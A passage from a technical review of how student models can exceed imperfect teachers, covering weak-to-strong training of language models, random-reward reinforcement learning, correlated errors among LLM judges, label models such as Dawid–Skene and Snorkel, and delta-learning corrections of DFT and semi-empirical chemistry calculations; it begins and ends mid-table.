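| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
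| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Among the students tested on general knowledge, OLMo2-13B benefited most from label selection, gaining less than 1 point from unselected labels and about 7 from trusted ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student's score, and report that these labels recovered 12% and 96% of the possible improvement. PGR measures progress from the teacher's score and gives 0.83 and 0.99. The untrained student already has a PGR of 0.81 because it was far more accurate than its teacher, so a high PGR does not necessarily mean that the labels contributed much.

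In the chess experiment, Qwen3-14B did better when trained on selected weak labels than on true ones. One possible cause is that the trust function favoured easier puzzles. Another is that some of the moves the dataset marked as wrong were better than the official solution, according to the chess program Stockfish. But when the researchers kept the selected puzzles and replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, the student still scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles rather than from better labels.

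They also trained a chain of Qwen models, each of which labelled puzzles for the next larger one. The final student solved 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. Burns and colleagues had tried a similar chain without selecting labels, and found that it helped on chess but only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

Trust functions still need enough true labels, on similar questions, to learn when the teacher is right. They worked on a new set of questions in the same format but were less reliable when the researchers moved them between kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. About 98% of the selected general-knowledge labels were correct, so in that case the student learned from nearly clean data.

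### Modelling the teacher's mistakes

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic used nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 as automated researchers to look for methods that need no true labels in training. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results. They raised PGR on chatbot preferences to 0.97, from the 0.23 that two people had reached by tuning known methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The work took about 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The agents could see the PGR of each attempt, so true labels did help them choose between methods.

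One of the leading methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong. It first prompts the untrained student to judge which of two chatbot answers is better, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. Averaging these preferences gives a first estimate of the probability that each answer is better.

The method then fits a model of the teacher's error rates. These can depend on how confident the teacher is, how strongly and consistently the student prefers one answer, and whether the two agree. Because there are no true labels to compare with, the method chooses the error rates that make the labels the teacher gave most probable, given the student's preferences.

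Bayes' rule combines the student's probabilities with the teacher's choice. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is unreliable on questions like this, it might choose B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% when A is. Its choice then favours B by a factor of only 1.5, which leaves A with a probability of about 73%. If the figures were 90% and 10%, the factor would be 9 and A's probability would fall to about 31%. The training label therefore favours A in the first case and B in the second.

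The student trains on these combined probabilities. The method then uses the student's new predictions to help re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and repeats the cycle once more. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation–maximisation (EM).

Im and Grigas proved that learning from noisy labels requires either some clean labels or a strong assumption. This method assumes that the student's initial preferences are informative. If the student and teacher share a mistake, the method cannot detect it and will make the student more confident in the wrong answer.

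Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production data. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked it to answer only A or B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would bring out more of what it knows. They did not test this, so there is no evidence yet that the method works at that scale.

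The methods the agents found also varied in how well they transferred to other tasks. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. Another reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. According to Wen and colleagues, this second method relied heavily on the untrained student's own answers, which were much less accurate for code.

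### Random and wrong rewards

The most extreme evidence for elicitation comes from training in which the teacher supplies no information. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several solutions to each mathematics problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with other rules, including a coin toss. They tested their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, of which it solved 49.4% before training.

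| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each solution had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from the model and the training procedure. Shao and colleagues noticed that about 65% of the model's solutions contained Python code, although the model could not run it. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. After training with random or wrong rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to about 90% or more.

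The switch to code cannot explain the whole gain from random rewards. If every solution had contained code and been right 60.9% of the time, the gain would have been only 11.5 points, about half the actual figure, so the solutions must also have improved in other ways.

Random and wrong rewards generally gave other models, such as Llama and OLMo, little improvement or made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect was much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended. Rewards that ignored the correct answer changed its score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage.

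Researchers disagree about the cause. In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but one at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so random updates can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

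*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports the main evidence. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training on spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. If so, these rewards brought out test answers the student already knew, rather than an ability to solve new problems.

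In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) report gains that contamination does not explain and calculate that the clipping effect is too small to account for these gains. Their explanation is that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong solutions, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and do less damage.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is incomplete too. It used newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model could not have memorised, to compare two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. One was from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after some training on more specialised data. Both trained on the same written solutions with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the solutions came from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9.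 When the solutions came from the earlier checkpoint, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points respectively. The quality of the solutions cannot explain the gap between the checkpoints, because both trained on the same ones.

Much earlier in pretraining, even rewards for correct answers barely helped. Those rewards became effective later, but random rewards produced large gains only once the specialised training had started. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that a checkpoint had to reach a certain stage before training on weak labels could improve on the teacher.

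Mao and colleagues also replaced the text of every problem with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction indicated the task, which is what weak labels do in elicitation.

These results make it harder to interpret a gain from weak labels. In the trust-function experiments, Qwen3-8B gained 7.1 points in competition mathematics from unchecked weak labels, compared with 8.5 from true labels. Some of the 7.1-point gain might have appeared with almost any labels. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test several model families and include a run with meaningless rewards for comparison.

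Training on random rewards is also unreliable. One of Mao and colleagues' runs raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%, but the 16 runs in that group gained an average of only 4.5 points, as noted above. Finding the successful run required a test with known answers.

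## Learning from several imperfect teachers

A student that starts with no knowledge can still become more accurate than its teachers if it has several teachers that make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With nine such teachers, the majority is right 90% of the time.

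A student trained on all the teachers' labels mixed together learns what share of the teachers give each answer. It can then give the most common answer without anyone having to count the votes.

If all three teachers err on the same questions, they always agree, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. Voting can even be less accurate than a single teacher. On 100 questions, the three teachers make 90 errors in total. If no two errors fall on the same question, the majority is always right. If the errors always fall in pairs, the majority is wrong on 45 questions and scores 55%.

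For numerical answers, suppose k teachers' errors each have variance σ² and every pair of teachers has error correlation ρ. The average of their answers then has an error variance of

σ²/k + (1 − 1/k)ρσ²

The first term shrinks as teachers are added, but the second approaches ρσ², so the variance can't fall below that value. If σ² is 9 and ρ is 0.4, three teachers give a variance of 5.4, nine give 4.2, and no number of teachers gives less than 3.6. Nine independent teachers would give 1. If all the teachers are also too high by 2 on average, averaging leaves that error unchanged.

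Collecting more labels from one teacher cancels only its random errors. Using several teachers can also cancel one teacher's systematic errors, if the others do not make the same ones.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used human chess players as the teachers. They trained separate models on games from the website Lichess by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated each model by its results in 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

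The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible continuations. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each continuation with the probability it learned, while near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is the average of its teachers' scores. In the example of three independent teachers, the imitator would copy one of them at random and be right 70% of the time. Near 0, it would give the majority answer and be right 78.4% of the time.

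At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. They surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and blunder in different ways, so that no single blunder is the most common move.

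The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, this group chose less varied moves than the lower-rated groups. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Three models are not much evidence, however. Both successful models stopped near 1500, so that rating may be the limit for a small model that cannot see the board.

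In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the teachers' errors by inventing a large set of facts and simulating experts who each knew 20% of them and held random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on texts by 100 of these experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. About 20 experts give the true answer to a typical question, while the other 80 give many different false answers, so the true answer is usually the most common.

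A model can also do better than its teachers when most of them share a misconception, if those who know a subject write about it more. Suppose a lawyer makes ten correct statements about a point of law and two other people each make two statements with the same mistake. Most of the three people are wrong, but the training text contains the correct answer ten times and the mistake four times. In simulations by Abreu and colleagues, models became highly accurate even though each expert knew at most 10% of the facts. This required many experts who wrote mostly about their own subjects.

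### Inferring reliability from agreement

A majority vote gives every teacher equal weight, even if some are much more reliable. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each source's reliability without any true labels. Machine-learning researchers call such methods label models.

Suppose each teacher is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. Write its accuracy as (1 + u)/2, so that u is 0 for a teacher that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. If two teachers' errors are independent, they agree with probability

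(1 + u₁u₂)/2

Three teachers have three pairwise agreement rates, which are enough to find all three accuracies. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of the u values for these pairs are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of A's u. If A is better than guessing, its u is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

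Dawid and Skene's method also allows for teachers that are more accurate on some answers than on others. It estimates these accuracies by expectation–maximisation, the same alternating procedure that Anthropic's automated researchers used with a single teacher.

In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built a system whose teachers are short rules written by experts. One rule, for example, labels a sentence as reporting a side effect if the word "causes" stands between a drug and a disease. Each rule can abstain. Snorkel estimates the rules' accuracies, combines their votes into a probability for each label, and trains a student on these probabilities. On five datasets, weighting the rules made the labels between 0.1 and 7 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The student can also label cases that no rule covers. All 33 rules abstained on one medical sentence, but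 the trained network correctly recognised that magnesium had caused a disease.

These estimates can go badly wrong if the teachers' errors are not independent. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten sources, of which five are independent and 99% accurate, and the other five always give identical answers, which are right half the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent rates the five identical sources as 100% accurate and the good ones as 50% accurate, because perfect accuracy is the easiest explanation for why independent sources would never disagree. Snorkel therefore looks for sources that agree suspiciously often and models the dependence between them.

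Comparing teachers doesn't reveal an error they all share. If two teachers answer 13 and 12, the truth could be 12.5, with one teacher slightly high and the other slightly low, or it could be 10, with both too high. Li and Cai show that the teachers' disagreements reveal only how their errors differ. Finding the part of the error they share requires true labels or an assumption about how the teachers went wrong.

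### Language models make similar mistakes

AI developers often use several language models as teachers or judges in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies.

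Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. The nine judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the first task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise that number above about 2.6. The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and that of a simulated panel whose judges had the same error rates but erred independently.

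| Task | Best judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

In the first three tasks, the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and many questions were ambiguous, so some shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with a narrow majority. But the errors were just as strongly correlated on RewardBench, which has fixed answers. Dawid and Skene's method did not help much either, and on MNLI it scored 70.7%, slightly below the simple vote. Using only the best judge would have been better on three of the four tasks, but identifying that judge requires true labels.

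Other recent results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a correct answer was outvoted on about 14% of questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research.

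Shared errors also matter when there is only one teacher, because a pretrained student can already answer questions, and its errors may overlap with the teacher's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more similar two models' answers are than their accuracies alone would produce. They then repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Average accuracy was 75.1% for the students before training, 79.2% for their teachers and 82.5% for the students after training.

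Goel and colleagues found that students gained less on tasks where they and their teachers made similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. Much of the raw correlation therefore reflects this accuracy gap, and similarity has a weaker effect of its own. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, adding more AI teachers will help less as the teachers improve.

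### Extrapolating from ordered teachers

Averaging cannot remove an error that all teachers share, but if the error shrinks in a regular way from one teacher to the next, the student can extrapolate. Suppose the truth is 10 and two teachers answer 16 and 13. Their average, 14.5, is worse than the second teacher's answer. If the second teacher is known to be better, moving another 3 in the same direction gives 10. But the order of the teachers gives only the direction of improvement, not the distance. If the truth were 12.5, the same step would increase the error from 0.5 to 2.5.

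In quantum chemistry, theory also supplies the distance. An ab initio calculation becomes more accurate as the chemist builds the orbitals from more basis functions. Standard basis sets come in numbered sizes, and for larger sets the remaining error in the correlation energy falls roughly as 1/X³, where X is the size. Two calculations are therefore enough to estimate the result for an infinitely large set:

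E(∞) = (4³E₄ − 3³E₃) / (4³ − 3³)

Suppose size 3 gives a correlation energy of −180.0 kcal/mol and size 4 gives −191.1. The formula gives −199.2, which is 8.1 below the size 4 value, whereas the drop from size 3 to size 4 was 11.1. It also predicts about −195.1 for size 5, which the chemist can check by running that calculation.

The smallest basis sets often do not follow this rule, and the Hartree–Fock part of the energy converges faster and needs a different formula. Extrapolation also magnifies random errors. The estimate here is 1.73 times the second result minus 0.73 times the first, so independent errors of size 1 in both would produce an error of about 1.9, compared with 0.7 from averaging. The most important limit is that the sequence converges to the chosen method's exact answer, which may not be the true one. Hartree–Fock, for example, leaves out electron correlation however large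 the basis set is.

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) extrapolated from ranked examples of behaviour. For each of eight Atari video games, they recorded 12 games by partly trained players and ranked them by score. They then trained a network to assign a reward to each moment of play, so that higher-ranked games had higher total rewards. A new player learned to maximise these rewards without seeing the score.

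This player beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout it scored 221, against the best demonstration's 32. But in Hero it scored 0, against 13,235. Brown and colleagues think the learned reward extrapolated poorly in this more complex game. In Pong the reward favoured long games, which had better results in the demonstrations but did not lead to clear wins. The rankings in these tests came from the true scores. When people ranked the demonstrations from video instead, they ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, and the method beat the best demonstration in five games.

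*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its method, W2S-OPD, uses two small models, one better than the other. For each possible next token, it subtracts the worse model's score from the better one's, multiplies the difference by a factor α, and adds it to the score from a frozen copy of the original student. The resulting scores define an artificial teacher. The student writes its own solutions and learns to match this teacher's probabilities at each token.

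For example, suppose there are two possible next tokens and the student gives the correct one a probability of 50%. The better small model gives it 40% and the worse one 20%. Copying the better model would lower the student's probability to 40%. But the correct token's odds are 2:3 under the better model and 1:4 under the worse one, which is an increase by a factor of about 2.7. With α at 1, the method multiplies the student's odds of 1:1 by the same factor, giving a target probability of about 73%.

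Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B as the student, which averaged 17.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems before training. The two small models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, scored 14.9% and 1.7%. After training, the student scored 23.0%. On programming tasks, it improved only from 57.6% to 58.8%.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics had raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 14.9% to 48.8%. A student that imitated the improved model directly reached 46.5%, while one that learned from the difference between the model before and after this training reached 51.8%, higher than its teacher. In programming, the student scored 60.9%, slightly below its teacher's 61.5%.

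As Yu and colleagues increased α, the students improved at first and then got worse on most tests. They suggest that a large α makes the teacher too different from the student for the student to learn from it. The direction can also be incomplete, because subtracting one small model's scores from the other's removes what they have in common, including shared mistakes. If both models score the same wrong answer above the right one by the same margin, the margins cancel, and a student that makes the same mistake gets no correction.

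## Correcting a distilled model with a few measurements

Extrapolating beyond several imperfect teachers works only if one knows how far to go. Measurements can show how far, because each one reveals the teacher's error in that case, give or take the measurement's own error. Measurements are usually too scarce to train a large model alone, but a few hundred can be enough to correct a model that has already learned from many of the teachers' labels.

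### Fine-tuning and delta-learning

Fine-tuning, a form of transfer learning, is one of the two main ways researchers combine a teacher's easily obtained labels with measurements. They first train a network on the teacher's labels, then continue training it on the measured outcomes, often holding some layers fixed so that it does not simply memorise the measurements. In the first stage the network learns which features of a case matter, and in the second it adjusts how it turns those features into an answer.

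In delta-learning, researchers subtract the teacher's answer from the measured outcome in each measured case and train a model to predict the difference. For a new case, they run the teacher and add the predicted difference:

corrected answer = teacher's answer + predicted difference

The teacher therefore has to run every time, whereas a fine-tuned network works alone.

The teacher's error can be much easier to learn than the true quantity. Suppose the truth in four cases is 43, 98, 15 and 66, and the teacher answers 40, 95, 12 and 63. Without the teacher, we could infer little about the other three cases from one measurement. But the teacher is always too low by 3, so one measurement is enough to correct all four answers. If the error grew steadily with the size of a molecule, two measurements would be enough to fit a line. If the error varied as irregularly as the truth, delta-learning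 would have no advantage. Delta-learning therefore works best on simple systematic errors, which are also the ones a student copies most easily.

Ramakrishnan, Rupp and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data meets Quantum Chemistry Approximations*, introduced delta-learning in its general form. They used 6,095 molecules that all have the formula C₇H₁₀O₂ but different structures, and predicted the heat needed to break each one into separate atoms. Their reference was G4MP2, a combination of expensive calculations that chemists consider about as accurate as experiment. For a new molecule, the predicted difference is

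Σ αᵢ × exp(−distance to molecule i / σ)

summed over the training molecules. The distance measures how much two structures differ, σ sets how quickly a training molecule's influence fades, and training finds the weights αᵢ. The table gives the average error, in kcal/mol, on molecules outside the training set for three different teachers.

| Training molecules | PM7 (semi-empirical) | PBE (DFT) | B3LYP (DFT) |
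|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher alone) | 6.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In a similar test on energies, every corrected teacher did better than a model that learned the G4MP2 values directly.

A teacher with large but regular errors can be easier to correct than one with small, irregular errors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also predicted the energy of each molecule's highest occupied orbital. The semi-empirical method ZINDO had an average error of 0.78 eV, and the DFT functional PBE0 had an error of more than 2 eV. Training a correction on 1,000 molecules reduced the errors to 0.23 eV for ZINDO and less than 0.1 eV for PBE0.

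They also tried refitting PM7's parameters to the new reference values, as in the semi-empirical methods described earlier. This gave the learned correction a better starting point, but the advantage vanished once the correction had more than 1,000 training molecules. PM7's equations are too rigid to represent the remaining error with any choice of parameters.

Learned corrections are less reliable for unusual cases. In a larger set of 134,000 organic molecules, PM7 was off by 86 kcal/mol for one molecule, and a correction trained on 10,000 others still left an error of 58. How well a correction works on new molecules also depends on the teacher. On about 3,000 new molecules that differed from the original set only in the three-dimensional arrangement of their atoms, the error of corrected B3LYP rose only from 0.7 to 0.8 kcal/mol. The error of corrected PM7 roughly doubled to 3.5, even though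 its correction was trained on five times as many molecules.

### Formation energies from DFT and experiment

In *Moving closer to experimental level materials property prediction using AI*, Jha, Gupta and colleagues (2022) used a 17-layer network to predict a crystal's formation energy from 271 numbers describing its composition and structure. Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, and it helps to show whether the compound is stable. They first trained the network on one of three databases of DFT calculations, then fine-tuned it on 522 measured formation energies and tested it on 137 other measurements. The table gives average errors in eV per atom.

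| DFT database | DFT training examples | DFT-trained network against DFT | DFT-trained network against experiment | Fine-tuned network against experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQMD | 352,711 | 0.042 | 0.120 | 0.064 |
| Materials Project | 101,716 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.078 |
| JARVIS | 20,388 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.087 |

A network trained only on the 522 measurements had an error of 0.327, far worse than any of these. The best result, 0.064, required both the measurements and the largest set of calculations.

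Before fine-tuning, the network trained on OQMD matched its teacher much more closely than the one trained on the Materials Project, but its predictions were further from experiment. After fine-tuning, it was the most accurate of the three. It had probably learned better features from its larger training set, and fine-tuning on the measurements then corrected much of the error it had copied from its teacher.

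Jha and colleagues also compared this best network with the DFT databases themselves, on the test compounds that each database contains.

| Database | Test compounds | Error of DFT | Error of the fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OQMD | 125 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Materials Project | 126 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| JARVIS | 108 | 0.072 | 0.071 |

The network was clearly more accurate than OQMD, its teacher. It beat the other two databases by only 0.003 and 0.001 eV per atom on a single test set of just over 100 compounds, so those differences could easily be due to chance. For comparison, two sets of measurements that Jha and colleagues examined differed from each other by an average of 0.054 eV per atom.

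The DFT figures also include corrections based on experiment. OQMD and the Materials Project adjust the energies of certain elements to bring calculated formation energies closer to measured ones, which OQMD does with a least-squares fit to measured compounds. The network's teacher therefore already included some experimental information. Some of the compounds used in OQMD's fit may also be in the test set, which would favour DFT.

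This approach can work without a deep network. In *Calibrating DFT Formation Enthalpy Calculations by Multifidelity Machine Learning*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to combine DFT and experimental data. It predicted measured values more accurately than several DFT functionals and deep transfer learning did.

### Is the teacher's error a lower bound?

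Jha and colleagues state that the discrepancy between DFT and experiment is a lower bound on the error of any model trained on DFT alone. Their results fit this claim. The three DFT-trained networks had errors of 0.120, 0.097 and 0.147 against experiment, while the databases they were trained on had errors of 0.078, 0.071 and 0.072 on most of the same compounds.

But the bound does not follow mathematically. If DFT is off by 0.078 on average and the student differs from DFT by an average of 0.042 on the same compounds, the student's average error can be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.120. It is 0.036 if every departure from DFT is towards the truth without overshooting, and 0.120 if every departure is away from the truth. Jha and colleagues' network had an error of exactly 0.120, but it is unlikely that every departure made DFT's error worse. The network probably matched DFT less closely on the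 experimental compounds than on the OQMD test set, where Jha and colleagues measured the 0.042.

The claim is better understood as a rule of thumb for teachers like DFT, whose errors are nearly all systematic. A student could still be more accurate than DFT by failing to copy some of those errors, but none of the three networks was.

The bound also applies only to the functional that supplied the labels. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) describes a commercial interatomic potential. Its developers concluded that errors in the PBE functional limited the potential's accuracy, so they switched to labels from r2SCAN, a newer functional that usually agrees better with experiment.

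### A better teacher or more measurements

*Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs* (2026) lets us compare the gain from a better teacher with the gain from measurements. Reents, Bercx and Pizzi started with formation energies calculated with PBEsol, a functional of the same type as PBE. They then replaced these energies with predictions from an existing potential trained on r2SCAN calculations, which required no new DFT calculations or measurements. Finally, they used delta-learning to correct both sets of energies towards experiment. They trained on 80% of the 1,384 compounds for which they had measurements, tested on the rest, and repeated this with 30 different splits. The table gives the average errors in thousandths of an eV (meV) per atom.

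| Source of the energies | Before correction | After correction with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| PBEsol calculations | 178 | 52 |
| Potential trained on r2SCAN | 85 | 49 |

Without measurements, switching the teacher from PBEsol to r2SCAN reduces the error by 93. Keeping PBEsol and adding measurements reduces it by 126. Once the measurements have corrected the energies, switching to r2SCAN reduces the error by only 3 more, which is within the variation between splits. Much of what r2SCAN gets right and PBEsol gets wrong must therefore be regular enough to learn from about 1,100 measurements.

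This comparison slightly understates the value of the better teacher, because the correction for PBEsol used internal features of the r2SCAN-trained potential as inputs. The figure of 52 therefore partly depends on that potential too. Reents and colleagues found that these features gave noticeably better results than a description of the composition alone, except with random forests.

The errors here are larger than those of Jha and colleagues' DFT databases mainly because Reents and colleagues started from DFT without fitted corrections. They report that the standard correction, which adjusts the energy of each element to match experiment, reduces the error from about 150 to 100 meV per atom. Their results exclude 13 compounds for which DFT and experiment differed by more than 500 meV per atom. However, they cite an earlier study that found no significant improvement when it corrected a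 better functional, SCAN, from which r2SCAN was developed.

In the split with the best result, the two-step correction still made 23% of the test compounds less accurate than uncorrected DFT, by an average of 37 meV per atom. The standard correction, applied to every element, made 32% of them less accurate, by an average of 79 meV per atom.

Corrections can also change which compounds appear stable. A compound is stable if its energy is low enough relative to competing compounds, so an error that affects all of them equally cancels out. A learned correction can disturb this cancellation by treating similar compounds differently. With the strictest definition of stability and very little regularisation, the correction changed the classification of more than 15% of compounds. Stronger regularisation reduced this to below 10%, and in some cases below 5%. When the researchers shuffled the corrections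 among the compounds, up to 45% of classifications changed. Some of these changes are presumably improvements. Most of the changes relative to PBEsol had already appeared when the researchers switched to r2SCAN.

Transferring a model from one functional to another can be hard. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning gave larger errors than a method that first refitted a constant energy for each element. Without refitting, the energies from the two functionals correlated too weakly for the earlier training to help much. Refitting removes the simplest part of the difference between them, so the network has to learn only the rest.

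### Better calculations for interatomic potentials

Researchers can correct a DFT-trained interatomic potential with a smaller number of more accurate calculations, which they use in place of measurements because nobody can directly measure the energy of a single arrangement of atoms. Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2019) did this for organic molecules in *Approaching coupled cluster accuracy with a general-purpose neural network potential*. They trained networks on DFT calculations for about 5 million arrangements, then fine-tuned them on coupled-cluster calculations for about 500,000 of these, holding two of the four hidden layers fixed. The table compares the average errors of the resulting potential, ANI-1ccx, in kcal/mol, with those of its DFT teacher and of potentials trained on only one of these two kinds of calculation.

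| Test | DFT | Trained on DFT | Trained on coupled cluster | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy differences between shapes of a molecule | 1.42 | 1.97 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
| Hydrocarbon reactions | 16.4 | 19.1 | – | 2.5 |
| Conversion of one isomer into another | 3.8 | 4.6 | – | 1.5 |

The DFT-trained potential was less accurate than DFT in all three tests, which again fits Jha and colleagues' claim. On reactions, its errors closely followed those of DFT. The potential trained on both kinds of label was far more accurate than DFT on reactions and isomers, but only matched it on molecular shapes. Delta-learning was about as accurate as fine-tuning but required running two networks for each prediction.

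The potential's forces also improved, although the researchers had no coupled-cluster forces to train on. Measured against another high-level method, the average force error fell from 4.7 to 3.4 kcal/mol per ångström, slightly below DFT's 3.7. In *Multi-fidelity learning for interatomic potentials*, Messerly, Matin and colleagues (2025) trained potentials on accurate energies together with forces that take less compute to calculate. The resulting potentials were almost as accurate as ones trained on accurate values of both. High-accuracy labels therefore do not have to cover everything the model predicts, provided the less accurate labels for the rest are good enough.

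The choice of cases to label also matters. In *Target-Distribution-Guided Cross-Functional Fine-Tuning of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nagai, Thomsen and Shiga (2026) fine-tuned a PBE-trained potential for titanium dioxide with labels from HSE06, a functional that requires more computation. In one version, they used HSE06 to recalculate 600 arrangements from a simulation run with the original potential. In the other, the potential proposed new arrangements during the simulation, and HSE06 energies determined whether each one was accepted. They then compared the crystal's volume per TiO₂ unit in simulations with each potential.

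| Source | Volume (cubic ångströms) |
|---|---|
| Original potential | 32.41 |
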